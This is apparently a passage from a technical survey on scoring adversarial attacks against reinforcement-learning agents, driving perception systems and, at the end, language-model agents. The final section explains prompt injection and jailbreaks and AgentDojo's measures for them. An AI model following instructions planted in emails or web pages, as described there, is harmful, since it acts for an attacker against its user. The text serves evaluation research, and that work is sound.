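| Worst action | maximise $\pi(a^- \mid \tilde s)$, where $a^-$ has the lowest $Q(s,a)$ | policy, with gradients, and action values |
| Action difference | maximise $\text{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \parallel \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde s)\bigr)$ | policy, with gradients |
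| Value | minimise $Q(s, \pi(\tilde s))$ | policy and critic, both with gradients |

The best-action score comes from Huang and colleagues, who in 2017 applied a standard attack on image classifiers to Atari agents, treating the preferred action as the correct label. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues objected that making the best action less likely doesn't necessarily make a bad one more likely. Suppose three actions are worth 10, 9.9 and 0, and the agent picks them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An attack that moves 0.5 of the probability from the first action to the second does very well on the best-action score but lowers the expected value only from 8.97 to 8.92. Moving 0.2 from the first action to the third lowers it to 6.97.

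Pattanaik and colleagues minimise $-\log \pi(a^- \mid \tilde s)$, which raises the probability of the worst action, $a^-$. They prove that this gives an "optimal" attack, but they define an attack as a perturbation that makes the worst action more likely, so the theorem doesn't cover the return. In their gradient-free version, the attacker tries several random perturbations and keeps the one that leads to the action with the lowest value.

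The scores in the other two rows usually take the form given in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020). The paper's maximal action difference attack needs no critic. When the agent draws its actions from a normal distribution with fixed variance, the score is proportional to the squared shift in the mean action, with each dimension divided by its variance. The score's gradient is zero at the unperturbed observation, so the search has to start by adding random noise to the observation. A harmless change of action also gets the same score as a disastrous one of the same size.

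When using the value score, the attacker should have the critic evaluate the agent's new action in the *true* state, because the perturbation changes what the agent sees but not, for example, where a walking robot's legs are. Zhang and colleagues found that earlier attacks had evaluated the action in the perturbed state, and that the corrected form worked better. This correction is hard to apply to many agents because they learn only $V(s)$, the expected return from a state, and no value for individual actions. Minimising $V(\tilde s)$ finds an observation that looks bad, but a robot may still walk well when its observation wrongly indicates that it is about to fall.

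### Robust Sarsa

A critic can also be inaccurate, or so sensitive to small changes that its gradient points nowhere useful. Robust Sarsa, the second attack from the 2020 paper, avoids relying on the agent's own critic by training a new one from recorded runs. The training loss has two parts:

$$L = \sum_i \bigl[r_i + \gamma Q(s'_i, a'_i) - Q(s_i, a_i)\bigr]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat a \text{ near } a_i} \bigl[Q(s_i, \hat a) - Q(s_i, a_i)\bigr]^2$$

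The first part of the loss trains the critic's value for each action to match the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the next action. The second part, weighted by λ, penalises the critic when a slight change in the action sharply changes its estimate. The attacker then uses the policy's gradients to minimise the new critic's value. Training the critic requires the states, actions and rewards from the agent's runs.

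The choice of score can decide whether an agent looks robust. Zhang and colleagues attacked a simulated two-legged walker by changing each normalised sensor reading by up to 0.05. Its return was 4,620 without an attack, 4,589 under an attack on the agent's own critic, 4,469 under the action-difference attack and 914 under Robust Sarsa. On a simulated humanoid, with a limit of 0.075, the return was 5,271 without an attack, 5,495 under the attack on the agent's own critic and 1,036 under Robust Sarsa.

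### What a changed action costs

Suppose one attack changes 60 of an agent's 100 actions, and each change lowers the return by 0.1 points. Another attack changes a single action at a junction, which sends the agent down the wrong road and lowers the return by 50 points.

| | Actions changed (higher = stronger) | Cost per change | Return lost (higher = stronger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small changes | 60% | 0.1 | 6 |
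| One change at a junction | 1% | 50 | 50 |

The action-change rate puts the first attack far ahead, although the second does more than eight times the damage. Weighting each change by its cost gives the right order. A standard result in reinforcement learning, the performance difference lemma, shows that this works in general:

$$J(\pi) - J(\tilde\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\Bigl[\sum_t \bigl(V(s_t) - Q(s_t, a_t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

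The left side is the return without the attack minus the return with it. The right side adds up, over the states the agent visits *under attack*, how much worse each action was than normal behaviour from that state. With an exact critic, an evaluator can compute the lost return by summing these per-step differences. Real critics are approximate, so the sum also includes their accumulated errors.

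Zhang and colleagues prove a weaker connection between changed actions and lost return. The largest possible loss of expected discounted return is at most α times the largest change in the agent's action distribution, measured by total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The constant is

$$\alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}$$

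where γ is the discount per step and $R_{\max}$ the largest absolute reward. With a discount of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is 19,802. The discounted return can't fall by more than 200 under those conditions, so the bound is informative only if the attack changes every action distribution by less than about 1%. It also works in one direction only. A small change in the agent's actions limits the damage, but a large change doesn't guarantee any.

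For one agent trained to play Pong, Zhang and colleagues proved that no perturbation within the budget of 1/255 would change any action during the test games, so none could lower the return in those games. For another Pong agent, they could not prove this for any action, yet the agent still scored the full 21 points under a 10-step gradient attack.

### When the best step makes a worse attack

An attacker who perturbs every step can also gain by letting the agent do well for a while. Suppose an agent reaches a fork where it can take an exit worth 6 points or continue to a second fork. At the second fork, it normally takes a road worth 10 points with probability 0.9 and a road worth nothing with probability 0.1. Continuing is worth 9 points on average, so it is the better action, and the agent chooses it with probability 0.8. The agent's expected return is 8.4. The attacker can shift the probabilities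 by up to 0.2 at the first fork and 0.5 at the second.

At the second fork, the attacker lowers the chance of the good road to 0.4, which reduces the fork's value to 4. At the first fork, an attacker using the best-action, worst-action or value score pushes the agent toward the exit, because the exit looks worse than continuing. The expected return is then 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.8. Pushing the agent away from the exit instead lowers the return to 4. The attacker gives up 0.6 points at the first fork but ensures that the agent reaches the second, where the attack does more harm. The action-difference score, if it uses total variation distance instead of KL divergence, rates both pushes at the first fork equally, since each moves 0.2 of the probability.

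The example is a numerical version of a construction in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, which proves that each of the four scores can miss the strongest attack even if the attacker optimises the score perfectly. The paper gives no conditions under which the scores are optimal, but one follows from the definition of $Q$. If the attacker perturbs a single step and the critic is exact, minimising the value score also minimises the return. If the attacker perturbs more than one step, it also has to consider which states the agent will reach.

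### Training an adversary on negative reward

An attacker can treat the search for perturbations as a control task of its own. In Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, the adversary is a second neural network, trained by ordinary reinforcement learning:

1. The adversary observes the true state and proposes a perturbation.
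2. The attack software clips the perturbation to the budget and adds it to the observation.
3. The agent acts on the perturbed observation and receives a reward $r$.
4. The adversary receives $-r$ and learns from it over many runs.

When the agent is fixed, the adversary's best policy is the strongest possible attack. The adversary must observe states and rewards and control what the agent sees, but it doesn't need the agent's gradients. The paper puts "optimal" in quotation marks when it describes the attack because training a neural network may not find the best policy.

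A small grid world in the same paper shows that an agent can have this weakness without using a neural network. The agent follows an exact, optimal table of actions and reaches its goal when there is no attack. But if the adversary can shift the agent's apparent position by one square, the agent repeatedly runs into the same trap.

The action space is a serious obstacle for this method when the observations are images, because the adversary has to learn a value for every pixel. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* splits the problem in its attack, PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director). A "director", trained on negative reward, decides how the agent's behaviour should change. An "actor", which involves no learning, uses the policy's gradients to find a perturbation that produces the change. For an agent that always takes its top action, the director names a target action $\hat a$ and the actor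 maximises

$$\pi(\hat a \mid \tilde s) - \max_{a \ne \hat a} \pi(a \mid \tilde s)$$

This is a targeted softmax margin, as in attacks on classifiers. In an Atari game, the director chooses from at most 18 actions. For an agent that samples its actions, the director instead chooses a direction in which to move the action probabilities, and the actor moves them as far as the budget allows. The paper proves that a strongest attack can always be reached this way, and that a perfect director with a perfect actor finds one. The actor in the experiments takes a single gradient step, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the measured results.

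### How the attacks compare

The table shows average returns over 50 episodes for agents that control four simulated bodies and were trained without a defence. A lower return means a stronger attack. The budget is the largest change allowed to any normalised sensor reading, and "critic" is an attack based on the method of Pattanaik and colleagues.

| Body | Budget | No attack | Random noise | Critic | Action difference | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
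|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 5,761 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

The critic attack did less damage than random noise on Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Robust Sarsa mostly made the HalfCheetah and Ant agents stop moving, while the learned adversary made them move backwards, which explains the negative returns. PA-AD was stronger than the learned adversary in three of the four environments.

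The attacks did not receive equal effort. The PA-AD figures are the best of 50 trained adversaries, and the Robust Sarsa figures are the best of 30 trained critics. Picking the lowest of many averages makes an attack look somewhat stronger than it is, but the gaps to the simpler scores are too large for this to explain. An evaluator who trained only one adversary, with default settings, would quite likely conclude that the agent was robust. In a search over 216 training settings on Walker2d, only one setting for the learned adversary brought the return to between 1,000 and 2,000, and most left it at 4,000 to 4,500. About a fifth of the PA-AD settings brought the return below 2,000.

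The Atari results show that a theoretically optimal score can do badly when the search is too hard. DQN and A2C are two standard ways of training agents. The averages cover 1,000 episodes, and the best-action column gives the stronger of two versions of that attack.

| Game and agent | Budget | No attack | Best action | Worst action | Action difference | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
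| Pong, DQN | 0.0002 | 21 | −14 | 14 | 15 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 15,823 | 5,765 | 36,074 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Boxing, DQN | 0.001 | 96 | 52 | 88 | 95 | 94 | 19 |
| Seaquest, A2C | 0.005 | 1,752 | 179 | not applicable | 46 | 1,752 | 4 |

The learned adversary trained for as many steps as PA-AD but hardly affected the agents. Among the simpler scores, best action was strongest in Pong and Boxing, worst action in RoadRunner, and action difference in Seaquest, so an evaluator can't safely pick one in advance. PA-AD produced the lowest average return in all 13 combinations of game and agent tested, although in one of them the best-action attack came close, with 2,337 against PA-AD's 2,304.

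The budgets are fractions of the full brightness range, and 12 of the 13 are smaller than one brightness level in an ordinary 256-level image file. Rounding to whole levels would erase such a perturbation. The results are therefore better evidence of how sensitive the networks are than of what an attacker could do by altering the picture on a screen.

### Agents with a learned model of the world

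*CIVA* and *WMAttack*, both from 2026, attack agents such as DreamerV3, which act from an internal summary of past frames. This summary makes attacks harder because it can dilute a perturbation to a single frame.

*CIVA*, short for critic-induced value-subspace attacks, minimises the critic's value estimate for the perturbed frame. It first collects 600 perturbations that lower this estimate and extracts the 32 directions that account for most of their variation. During the attack, it adjusts only the coefficients of these 32 directions, instead of 12,288 pixel values, and smooths them from frame to frame. With a budget of 24/255, it reduced the return of a walking figure by 26% and the agent's Pong score from 21 to 3.

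Zhang and colleagues criticised this type of score because it measures how low the critic's value estimate is for the false picture. One result in the paper fits their criticism. An attack that minimised the same score with all 12,288 pixel values reduced the walking figure's return by only 13%. More freedom should make it easier to lower the estimate in each frame, yet this attack did about half the damage. The main results don't list the value estimates next to the returns, so the larger search may simply have been worse at lowering the estimate.

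*CIVA* reports both the return and the change in the agent's action distribution, measured by KL divergence, for six attacks. A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put the attacks in the same order, and −1 means the reverse order. Calculated from the paper's figures, the rank correlation between divergence and loss of return is 0.83 in Pong, 0.37 for the walking figure and −0.93 in the survival game Crafter. In Crafter, the attack with the largest divergence, 1.960, reduced the return the least, while the two with the smallest, 0.310 and 0.326, reduced it the most.

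The comparison covers only six attacks, and the returns are questionable. The paper describes them as averages over five episodes, but all the Pong averages are whole numbers, which would be very unlikely. The comparison also provides little evidence about PA-AD, because the version that *CIVA* describes is a learned adversary without a director or an actor.

Variants of *CIVA* on the walking task give clearer evidence. The full attack had a divergence of 1.130. Replacing the critic's long-term estimate with the agent's prediction of the immediate reward left the divergence almost as high, at 1.054, but reduced the return by only 5%. A version limited to random directions had a divergence of just 0.058 and reduced the return by 7%.

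Guo and colleagues use a per-step measure at a different stage, in the utility that *WMAttack* computes from complete runs for each candidate attack $c$:

$$U(c) = D(c) + w_f F(c) - w_r \log(1 + T(c)) - w_v V(c)$$

Here $D$ is the normalised drop in return, $F$ the action instability, $T$ the running time and $V$ the variation between runs, and the $w$ terms are weights. Higher values of $D$ and $F$ indicate a stronger attack. Since the search measures $D$ directly, it can reject an attack that changes many actions without reducing the return, unless the bonus for instability makes up for the lack of a drop in return. With $w_f = 1$, for example, an attack with a drop of 0.3 and 90% of actions changed would score higher than one with a drop of 0.9 and 20% changed, other things being equal.

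The share of changed actions was a rough guide to damage at best. On DreamerV3's Atari games, the full method changed 66% of actions with an average drop of 1.034, and random search changed 38% with a drop of 0.446. On a set of continuous-control tasks, random search changed 72% of actions with a drop of only 0.352. Almost any perturbation alters the action slightly in continuous control, so the change rate also depends on the threshold for counting a change. When Guo and colleagues removed both of their search aids in an Atari test, the share of changed actions rose from 57% to 60% while the drop fell from 0.665 to 0.615. The rising averages are also weak evidence that instability causes damage, because the utility selects for both.

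### Checking a per-step score against return

An evaluator who wants to rely on a per-step score can plot it against the measured loss of return, with one point per attack on the same agent. Twenty or thirty attacks would be a reasonable start, including random noise, searches using several different scores, and at least one adversary trained on negative reward. Each point should average enough episodes that noise in the return is small compared with the differences between attacks. All the attacks in one plot should have the same budget, because a larger budget tends to increase both the score and the damage. A plot that mixes budgets can therefore show a strong correlation even if the score doesn't predict which of two attacks with the same budget does more damage.

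Points with a low score and a large loss of return matter most, because they represent attacks that a search using this score would discard. If there are several, the search can still use the score to find candidates with little compute, but it has to choose between them by measured return. PA-AD and *WMAttack* both work roughly this way. A good correlation among weak attacks may not hold for stronger ones.

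A robustness claim based on a single weak search score deserves little trust, and even a strong attack can become outdated. An Ant agent trained to keep its actions stable under perturbation had a return of 2,511 under the learned adversary, the strongest attack known in early 2021. PA-AD later reduced that return to −1,296 with the same budget. It also reduced the return of another Ant agent, trained against learned adversaries, from 3,765 to 220.

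PA-AD can overstate the robustness of an agent trained against it. A Hopper agent trained this way kept a return of 2,521 under PA-AD but only 1,529 under the older learned adversary. An evaluation therefore needs at least one strong attack that the agent was not trained against.

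## Checking whether detector scores predict driving failures

A detector's miss rate is also a per-step score, because it is measured one camera frame at a time. Cao and colleagues designed PASR on the view that even one undetected pedestrian is a safety concern, but whether the car hits anyone depends on how the rest of its system handles the miss over the next few seconds.

### From a missed sign to the stop line

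Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph with a camera that takes 20 frames a second, so it moves about 0.7 m between frames. The detector misses the sign in one frame. Four later stages determine whether this matters:

1. The tracker links detections from successive frames into one object with a position and a speed. It usually starts a track after a set number of detections in a row and deletes it after a set number of frames without a match. If the sign already has a track, a short gap changes nothing. If it doesn't, the miss restarts the count.
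2. The planner decides where to stop. Braking at 6 m/s², the car needs about 15 m. A miss at 40 m is harmless if the sign has a track by the time the car is 15 m away, but a first detection at 10 m comes too late.
3. The controller turns the plan into braking and steering. Some driving systems have rules at this stage that override a plan that strays too far from the route.
4. The next frame comes from a new position. The sign is now larger in the image and usually easier to detect. After a steering error, though, the camera looks out from the wrong part of the lane, and the mistake can grow.

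Engineers call a test that includes the last stage closed-loop, because the car's own movements determine what the detector receives next.

### Printed stop signs and a simulated car

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested published stop-sign attacks at all of these stages. They printed signs carrying three attacks from 2018 to 2022 (RP2, SIB and FTE) and filmed them with a phone along the driving lane, from 45 m away to 4 m. They divided the approach into eight 5 m ranges and a 1 m range nearest the sign, and measured how often four detectors found the sign in each range.

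The researchers simulated the driving with a standard tracker and planning and control methods from existing driving software. The simulator supplied a correct detection of the sign in every frame, and the researchers' software randomly dropped detections at the miss rate measured for the car's distance from the sign. They ran each attack ten times at 25, 30 and 35 mph, from different starting positions.

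The component attack success rate (ASR), here the miss rate averaged over the nine ranges, reached 71.2% for RP2 on YOLOv2. Yet Wang, Luo and colleagues report that the car did not cross the stop line in any run with any of the attacks. They found that the tracker was always tracking the sign before the car reached its braking distance. At 30 mph, for instance, YOLOv3 still detected the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 m, just before the car had to brake.

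The zero probably covers fewer cases than it seems to. A later table includes only speeds at which the car always stopped for a clean sign, and it omits YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph, which suggests that the car sometimes ran a clean sign at those speeds. This would be unsurprising for YOLOv2, since it never detected a clean sign beyond 20 m and a car at 35 mph needs about 20 m to stop.

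Dropping frames at random may also understate the danger. Real misses can come in long runs, for example while glare covers the sign. A tracker is more likely to lose the sign during one long run of misses than during the same number of scattered misses.

### How much of the 71.2% came from the attack

The 71.2% is the unweighted average of the miss rates for nine distance ranges. In five of those ranges, YOLOv2 missed even the unattacked sign every time because it was too far away. The same average for the clean sign, calculated from the published table, is 66.4%, so RP2 added 4.8 points. The table below shows this calculation for all five pairings. The last column is the attack gain, which is the failure rate under attack minus the rate without it, calculated before rounding.

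| Detector and attack | Missed under attack (ASR) | Missed without attack | Attack gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, RP2 | 71.2% | 66.4% | 4.8 |
| YOLOv3, SIB | 53.1% | 44.5% | 8.6 |
| YOLOv3, FTE | 53.3% | 44.5% | 8.8 |
| YOLOv5, FTE | 41.0% | 26.0% | 14.9 |
| Faster R-CNN, SIB | 5.2% | 0% | 5.2 |

The attack on YOLOv2 is almost 14 times as strong as the one on Faster R-CNN when measured by ASR, but slightly weaker when measured by attack gain.

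Even the 4.8-point gain overstates the attack's effect. The range from 4 to 5 m contributes 4.6 of those points because it counts as much as ranges five times as long. Weighting each range by its length reduces the gain to 1.2 points. Between 10 and 20 m, where a car at 25 mph has to detect the sign, YOLOv2 detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one. In this case, the attack caused hardly any additional detection errors for the tracker and planner to compensate for.

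The YOLOv5 result is better evidence that a driving system can tolerate detection errors. The attack raised YOLOv5's miss rate by 41 percentage points between 25 and 30 m and by 48 points between 30 and 35 m, but even at 35 mph the car still had time to detect the sign before reaching its braking distance of about 20 m.

### Moving the misses to where the car needs the sign

Wang, Luo and colleagues then changed how the attacks train the patch in two ways. First, they sampled sign sizes in proportion to $1/s^2$, where $s$ is the sign's size in pixels. Earlier attacks weighted every size equally, but a car moving at constant speed records most of its frames far from the sign, where the sign looks small, and the share of frames at each size is proportional to $1/s^2$. Second, they trained only on distances between the braking distance and the farthest point at which the detector can find a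 clean sign.

The effect is clearest for RP2 on YOLOv2 at 25 mph, where the braking distance is about 10 m. The middle columns show the percentage of frames in which the detector missed the sign.

| Sign | 4–5 m | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | Beyond 20 m | Average | Runs past the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattacked | 0 | 0 | 28.7 | 68.7 | 100 | 66.4 | 0% |
| Original attack | 41.8 | 10.0 | 23.8 | 65.4 | 100 | 71.2 | 0% |
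| New size sampling only | 4.4 | 13.7 | 51.2 | 99.3 | 100 | 74.2 | 90% |
| Both changes | 36.1 | 65.8 | 88.0 | 100 | 100 | 87.8 | 100% |

The new size sampling alone raised the average miss rate by only 3 percentage points, but the violation rate rose from 0 to 90%. The extra misses occurred at distances of 10 to 20 m. Missing half the frames between 10 and 15 m was enough to cause violations, presumably because the tracker needs several detections in a row.

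Together, the two changes raised the violation rate from 0 to an average of 72% across the six combinations of attack and speed in the comparison. The paper calls this an increase of around 70%, meaning percentage points. Results varied widely between speeds. On YOLOv5, the redesigned attack succeeded in every run at 35 mph and in 80% at 30 mph, but at 25 mph it needed an extra training term to succeed in even one run out of ten.

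The original attacks also caused driving failures under some conditions. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested FTE on YOLOv5 at 35 mph with three tracker settings and two braking strengths. It caused no violations with hard braking at 6 m/s², but with gentle braking at 3.4 m/s² it caused violations in 20% of runs under one tracker setting and 50% under another. In simulated runs with pedestrians, an older attack printed on a T-shirt led to collisions in 47% of runs, and the redesigned version in 82%.

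Neither of these tests includes results without an attack. A car braking gently from 35 mph needs about 36 m to stop, and at that distance YOLOv5 found even the clean sign in only about a quarter of frames, so some of the violations might have happened anyway.

### Trackers can also prolong an error

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) had already shown in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* why brief misses often have no effect. They used settings recommended at the time for video at 30 frames a second, which start a track after 6 detections and delete it after 60 missed frames. An attack would therefore have to cause two seconds of unbroken misses to erase an object, which they concluded would need a success rate of over 98% per frame. Even that may not be enough, because if misses are independent, a rate of 59 in 60 (98.3%) produces 60 misses in a row only 36% of the time.

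This requirement depends heavily on the software. Wang, Luo and colleagues took settings from two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware. Apollo's settings delete a track after 6 missed frames, and Autoware's after 5.

Jia and colleagues also exploited the tracker with an attack that removes the true box around a vehicle and creates another of similar shape, shifted slightly to one side. The tracker matches the false box to the existing track and estimates that the vehicle is moving sideways. When the true box returns, it may be too far from the predicted position to match. The false track can then persist for two seconds, so a parked car seems to pull out into the road, while the real vehicle is missing for the 0.2 seconds it takes to start a new track.

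On 20 clips of recorded driving, the attack worked nearly every time after three attacked frames. Attacks that only removed the box succeeded in at most 25% of cases. Three frames are 1% of a ten-second clip, so an average miss rate would make the attack look negligible. The test was digital and ended at the tracker's output, so it doesn't show how a car would have reacted.

### Production cars that remember signs

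Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested the same three attacks on four production cars. Because the cars' software is secret, they trained the attacks on publicly available detectors. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Two of the 30 combinations of attack, substitute detector, sign and car succeeded, a rate of 6.67%. Both succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 failed in every run. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks trained on one detector and tested on another.

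One possible reason is memory. Three of the four cars still remembered a sign a full minute after the researchers had taken it away, and forgot it only after driving past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could recognise it. An attack that makes a false sign appear has to succeed only once. With $m$ such moments and a success rate of $f_j$ at each, the rates for the whole approach are

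$$\text{hiding} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j \qquad\qquad \text{appearing} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - f_j)$$

Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of success at each of five independent moments. A hiding attack that must succeed at all five works about 3% of the time, while an appearing attack that needs to succeed only once works about 97% of the time. The average success rate over frames is 50% for both.

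Wang, Xie and colleagues applied a version of this formula to RP2 on YOLOv2, using the same measured miss rates as the 2023 study. Averaging those rates over 0 to 30 m instead of 4 to 45 m lowers the ASR from 71.2% to 56.8%. With memory included, the success rate is 6.6%. The formula also gives a hiding rate of zero to a clean sign that the detector never misses at close range, so distant misses of that sign don't count as attack successes.

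Including memory can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. The hiding version of SIB was about three times as successful per frame as the appearing version, but with memory included, it succeeded 45.1% of the time and the appearing version 87.6%. A more recent result also suggests that making a false sign appear is easier than hiding a real one. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), altered signs made two production systems display a false speed limit or a children-crossing sign in 97% of runs.

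But memory doesn't fully explain the results for the four cars, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the only car that was fooled had it. The attacks were trained on a substitute detector and may have failed to transfer. The tests also took place at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. At that speed, a car takes over 20 seconds to cover 50 m, so its detector has many more chances to find the sign than it would on a road.

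### Attacks on complete driving agents

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked three complete agents from a public driving competition in the CARLA simulator, without changing the agents' code. Patches meant to stop the car worked on all three agents, but those meant to steer it out of its lane failed, even though they changed the direction that the agents' neural networks predicted.

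The later stages had corrected the error, so an evaluator who looked only at the predicted direction would have counted these attacks as successes. Two of the agents, TCP and NEAT, compare the predicted path with the next GPS point on the route and use the GPS direction if the two are too far apart. When Wong and colleagues switched off this rule in TCP, the same patches caused a lane violation. NEAT still followed the bend without its rule, probably because its controller smoothed out the change. According to Wong and colleagues' analysis, the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

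*SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, similarly reports that a false object directly ahead forces the car to stop, but that errors that affect the plan indirectly, such as a missed traffic sign, lead to braking or collisions only in carefully designed scenarios.

How long an attack stays in view also matters. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani (2026) put patches on the clothes of simulated pedestrians to make a car stop. The attack failed in all ten runs with one pedestrian and in all ten with two standing still. With two moving together, it stopped the car in up to half of the runs.

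A test in a driving simulator isn't necessarily closed-loop. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses CARLA to render its patches on trucks, but evaluates them there by their effect on the detector's boxes and mAP. Those results show how the patches affect detection in a realistic scene, but not whether a car would crash.

System-level counts can also hide an attack's effects. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) studies false messages between simulated vehicles. There were 66 collisions both without an attack and under a combined attack, but seven of those under attack were linked to attacked messages in the logs. The attack had changed which vehicles crashed without changing the total, and this could be seen only with a record of each message, command and trajectory.

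### When component scores do predict driving

Component scores can predict driving performance well when nobody is attacking. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested 16 versions of laser-based detectors in the same simulated car. The strength of average precision's correlation was 0.805 with CARLA's driving score and 0.903 with the number of collisions. Scoring a detector took about four minutes, while the driving test took three days.

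The choice of score matters even without an attack. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares eight driving methods on recorded scenes and in simulation. The distance between the planned path and a human driver's path had no significant correlation with driving quality, while a combined score for safety and progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with it.

Attacks can weaken the relationship between a detector's score and driving performance. In *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, Sato and Chen (2022) compared lane accuracy, the share of lane points placed within 20 pixels of the true line, with how far a simulated car strayed from the lane centre within one second. Without an attack, the correlation was between −0.57 and −0.65 for the four models they tested. A useful accuracy score should have a negative correlation with straying, though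 Sato and Chen interpret this result as a sign that accuracy is misleading. The evidence against accuracy comes from the tests with an adversarial patch on the road, where the correlation weakened to between −0.27 and 0.08.

| Model under attack | Lane accuracy (higher = better) | Distance from lane centre (lower = better) |
|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 68% | 0.48 m |
| UltraFast | 60% | 0.58 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 59% | 0.38 m |
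| LaneATT | 51% | 0.72 m |

PolyLaneNet ranked third in accuracy but kept the car closest to the centre. Its lines were often offset from the true ones but roughly parallel. Such an offset disturbs the steering less than a line that curves the wrong way.

Sato and Chen's alternative stays close to the component level. The car steers briefly using the lines detected in one frame, then is assumed to have perfect lane detection, and the score measures how far it strays. Under attack, this score correlated with the full driving result at 0.93 to 0.97. Part of the agreement comes from the test design, because they calculated the score on frames from the path the attacked car had already taken. Still, the result suggests that a component score can predict driving well if it gives more weight to the errors that affect steering.

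### What each level of testing can establish

The strongest reason to keep component scores is that a driving result applies only to one car with one set of settings. FTE on YOLOv5 caused no violations when the car braked hard and many when it braked gently, though the detector's miss rates were the same. A laboratory can also repeat a detector test exactly, whereas Wang, Xie and colleagues needed over two hours per car for three runs of each test and had to keep the daylight comparable. They say their measures don't make component scores worthless.

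| Test | Can establish | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Detector on recorded frames | at which distances the attack causes misses that a clean object doesn't | whether the car finds the object in time |
| Detector and tracker | how long the object is missing or in the wrong place | whether the car drives differently |
| Closed-loop simulation | whether one driving system breaks a rule or crashes under stated settings | other software, real cameras and real light |
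| Production car | whether that model fails in the conditions tested | the cause, other models and rare failures |

A component result is much more useful if the evaluator publishes miss rates at each distance, for both the attacked and the clean object, instead of one average. Researchers with a different tracker or braking distance can then feed those rates into their own simulator, as Wang, Luo and colleagues did, without printing another sign.

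## Scoring attacks on language-model agents and language-driven robots

A language-model agent reads text, decides what to do and calls tools, such as an email client or a bank's payment system. Instructions and data both reach it as text, and attackers exploit this. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in a web page, email or file, and the agent may follow them when it reads the text while working for its user. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to make the model write something its developer trained it to refuse.

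Language-model agents and language-driven robots have no agreed reward. A driving simulator can add up progress and infractions, but an assistant that might leak a password, delete a file or pay the wrong person has no comparable total. Evaluators therefore count events. When the agent uses tools, a program can detect an event by inspecting the final state, for example by checking whether the agent sent a certain email. For written answers, evaluators usually use a second language model as the judge.

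A program check returns the same result every time but detects only what its author specified. If it looks for one stolen file and the agent leaks another, the attack counts as a failure. A language-model judge can recognise a wider range of harms, but it makes mistakes, and an injection that fools the agent may also fool the judge. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses program checks partly for that reason.

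### Three measures from AgentDojo

AgentDojo simulates an office, a messaging service, a travel agency and a bank. It matches 97 ordinary user tasks with attacker goals from the same setting, giving 629 pairs. Its three measures have become common in work on prompt injection.

| Measure | What it counts | A stronger attack makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Task success without attack ("benign utility") | user tasks completed when nobody attacks | no change |
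| Task success under attack ("utility under attack") | pairs in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects | lower |
| Attacker-goal success ("targeted attack success rate") | pairs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted | higher |

Suppose an agent completes 80% of its tasks without an attack. Attack A makes it abandon most tasks, but it never does what the attacker asked. Attack B makes it carry out the attacker's goal in 30% of pairs and then finish the user's task as usual.

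| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| User's task completed | 20% | 80% |
| User's task completed without harmful side effects | 20% | 50% |
| Attacker's goal reached | 0% | 30% |

Attack A fails completely when scored by attacker-goal success, but it is the stronger attack when scored by the drop in task success, which is 60 points for A and 30 for B. A company that relies on the agent to answer customers would care about attack A, while one that gives the agent access to a bank account would worry more about attack B.

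The first two rows also show why the wording of the second measure matters. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) describes utility under attack simply as the share of cases in which the agent completed the user's task. Under that description, attack B has no effect on utility.

The same paper has a real example in which the measures disagree. On the easiest AgentDojo tasks, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra training never carried out the attacker's goal, but it completed only 28.18% of the user tasks under attack. An evaluator needs the model's success rate on the same tasks without an attack to tell whether the attack disrupted it or the small model was simply bad at the tasks.

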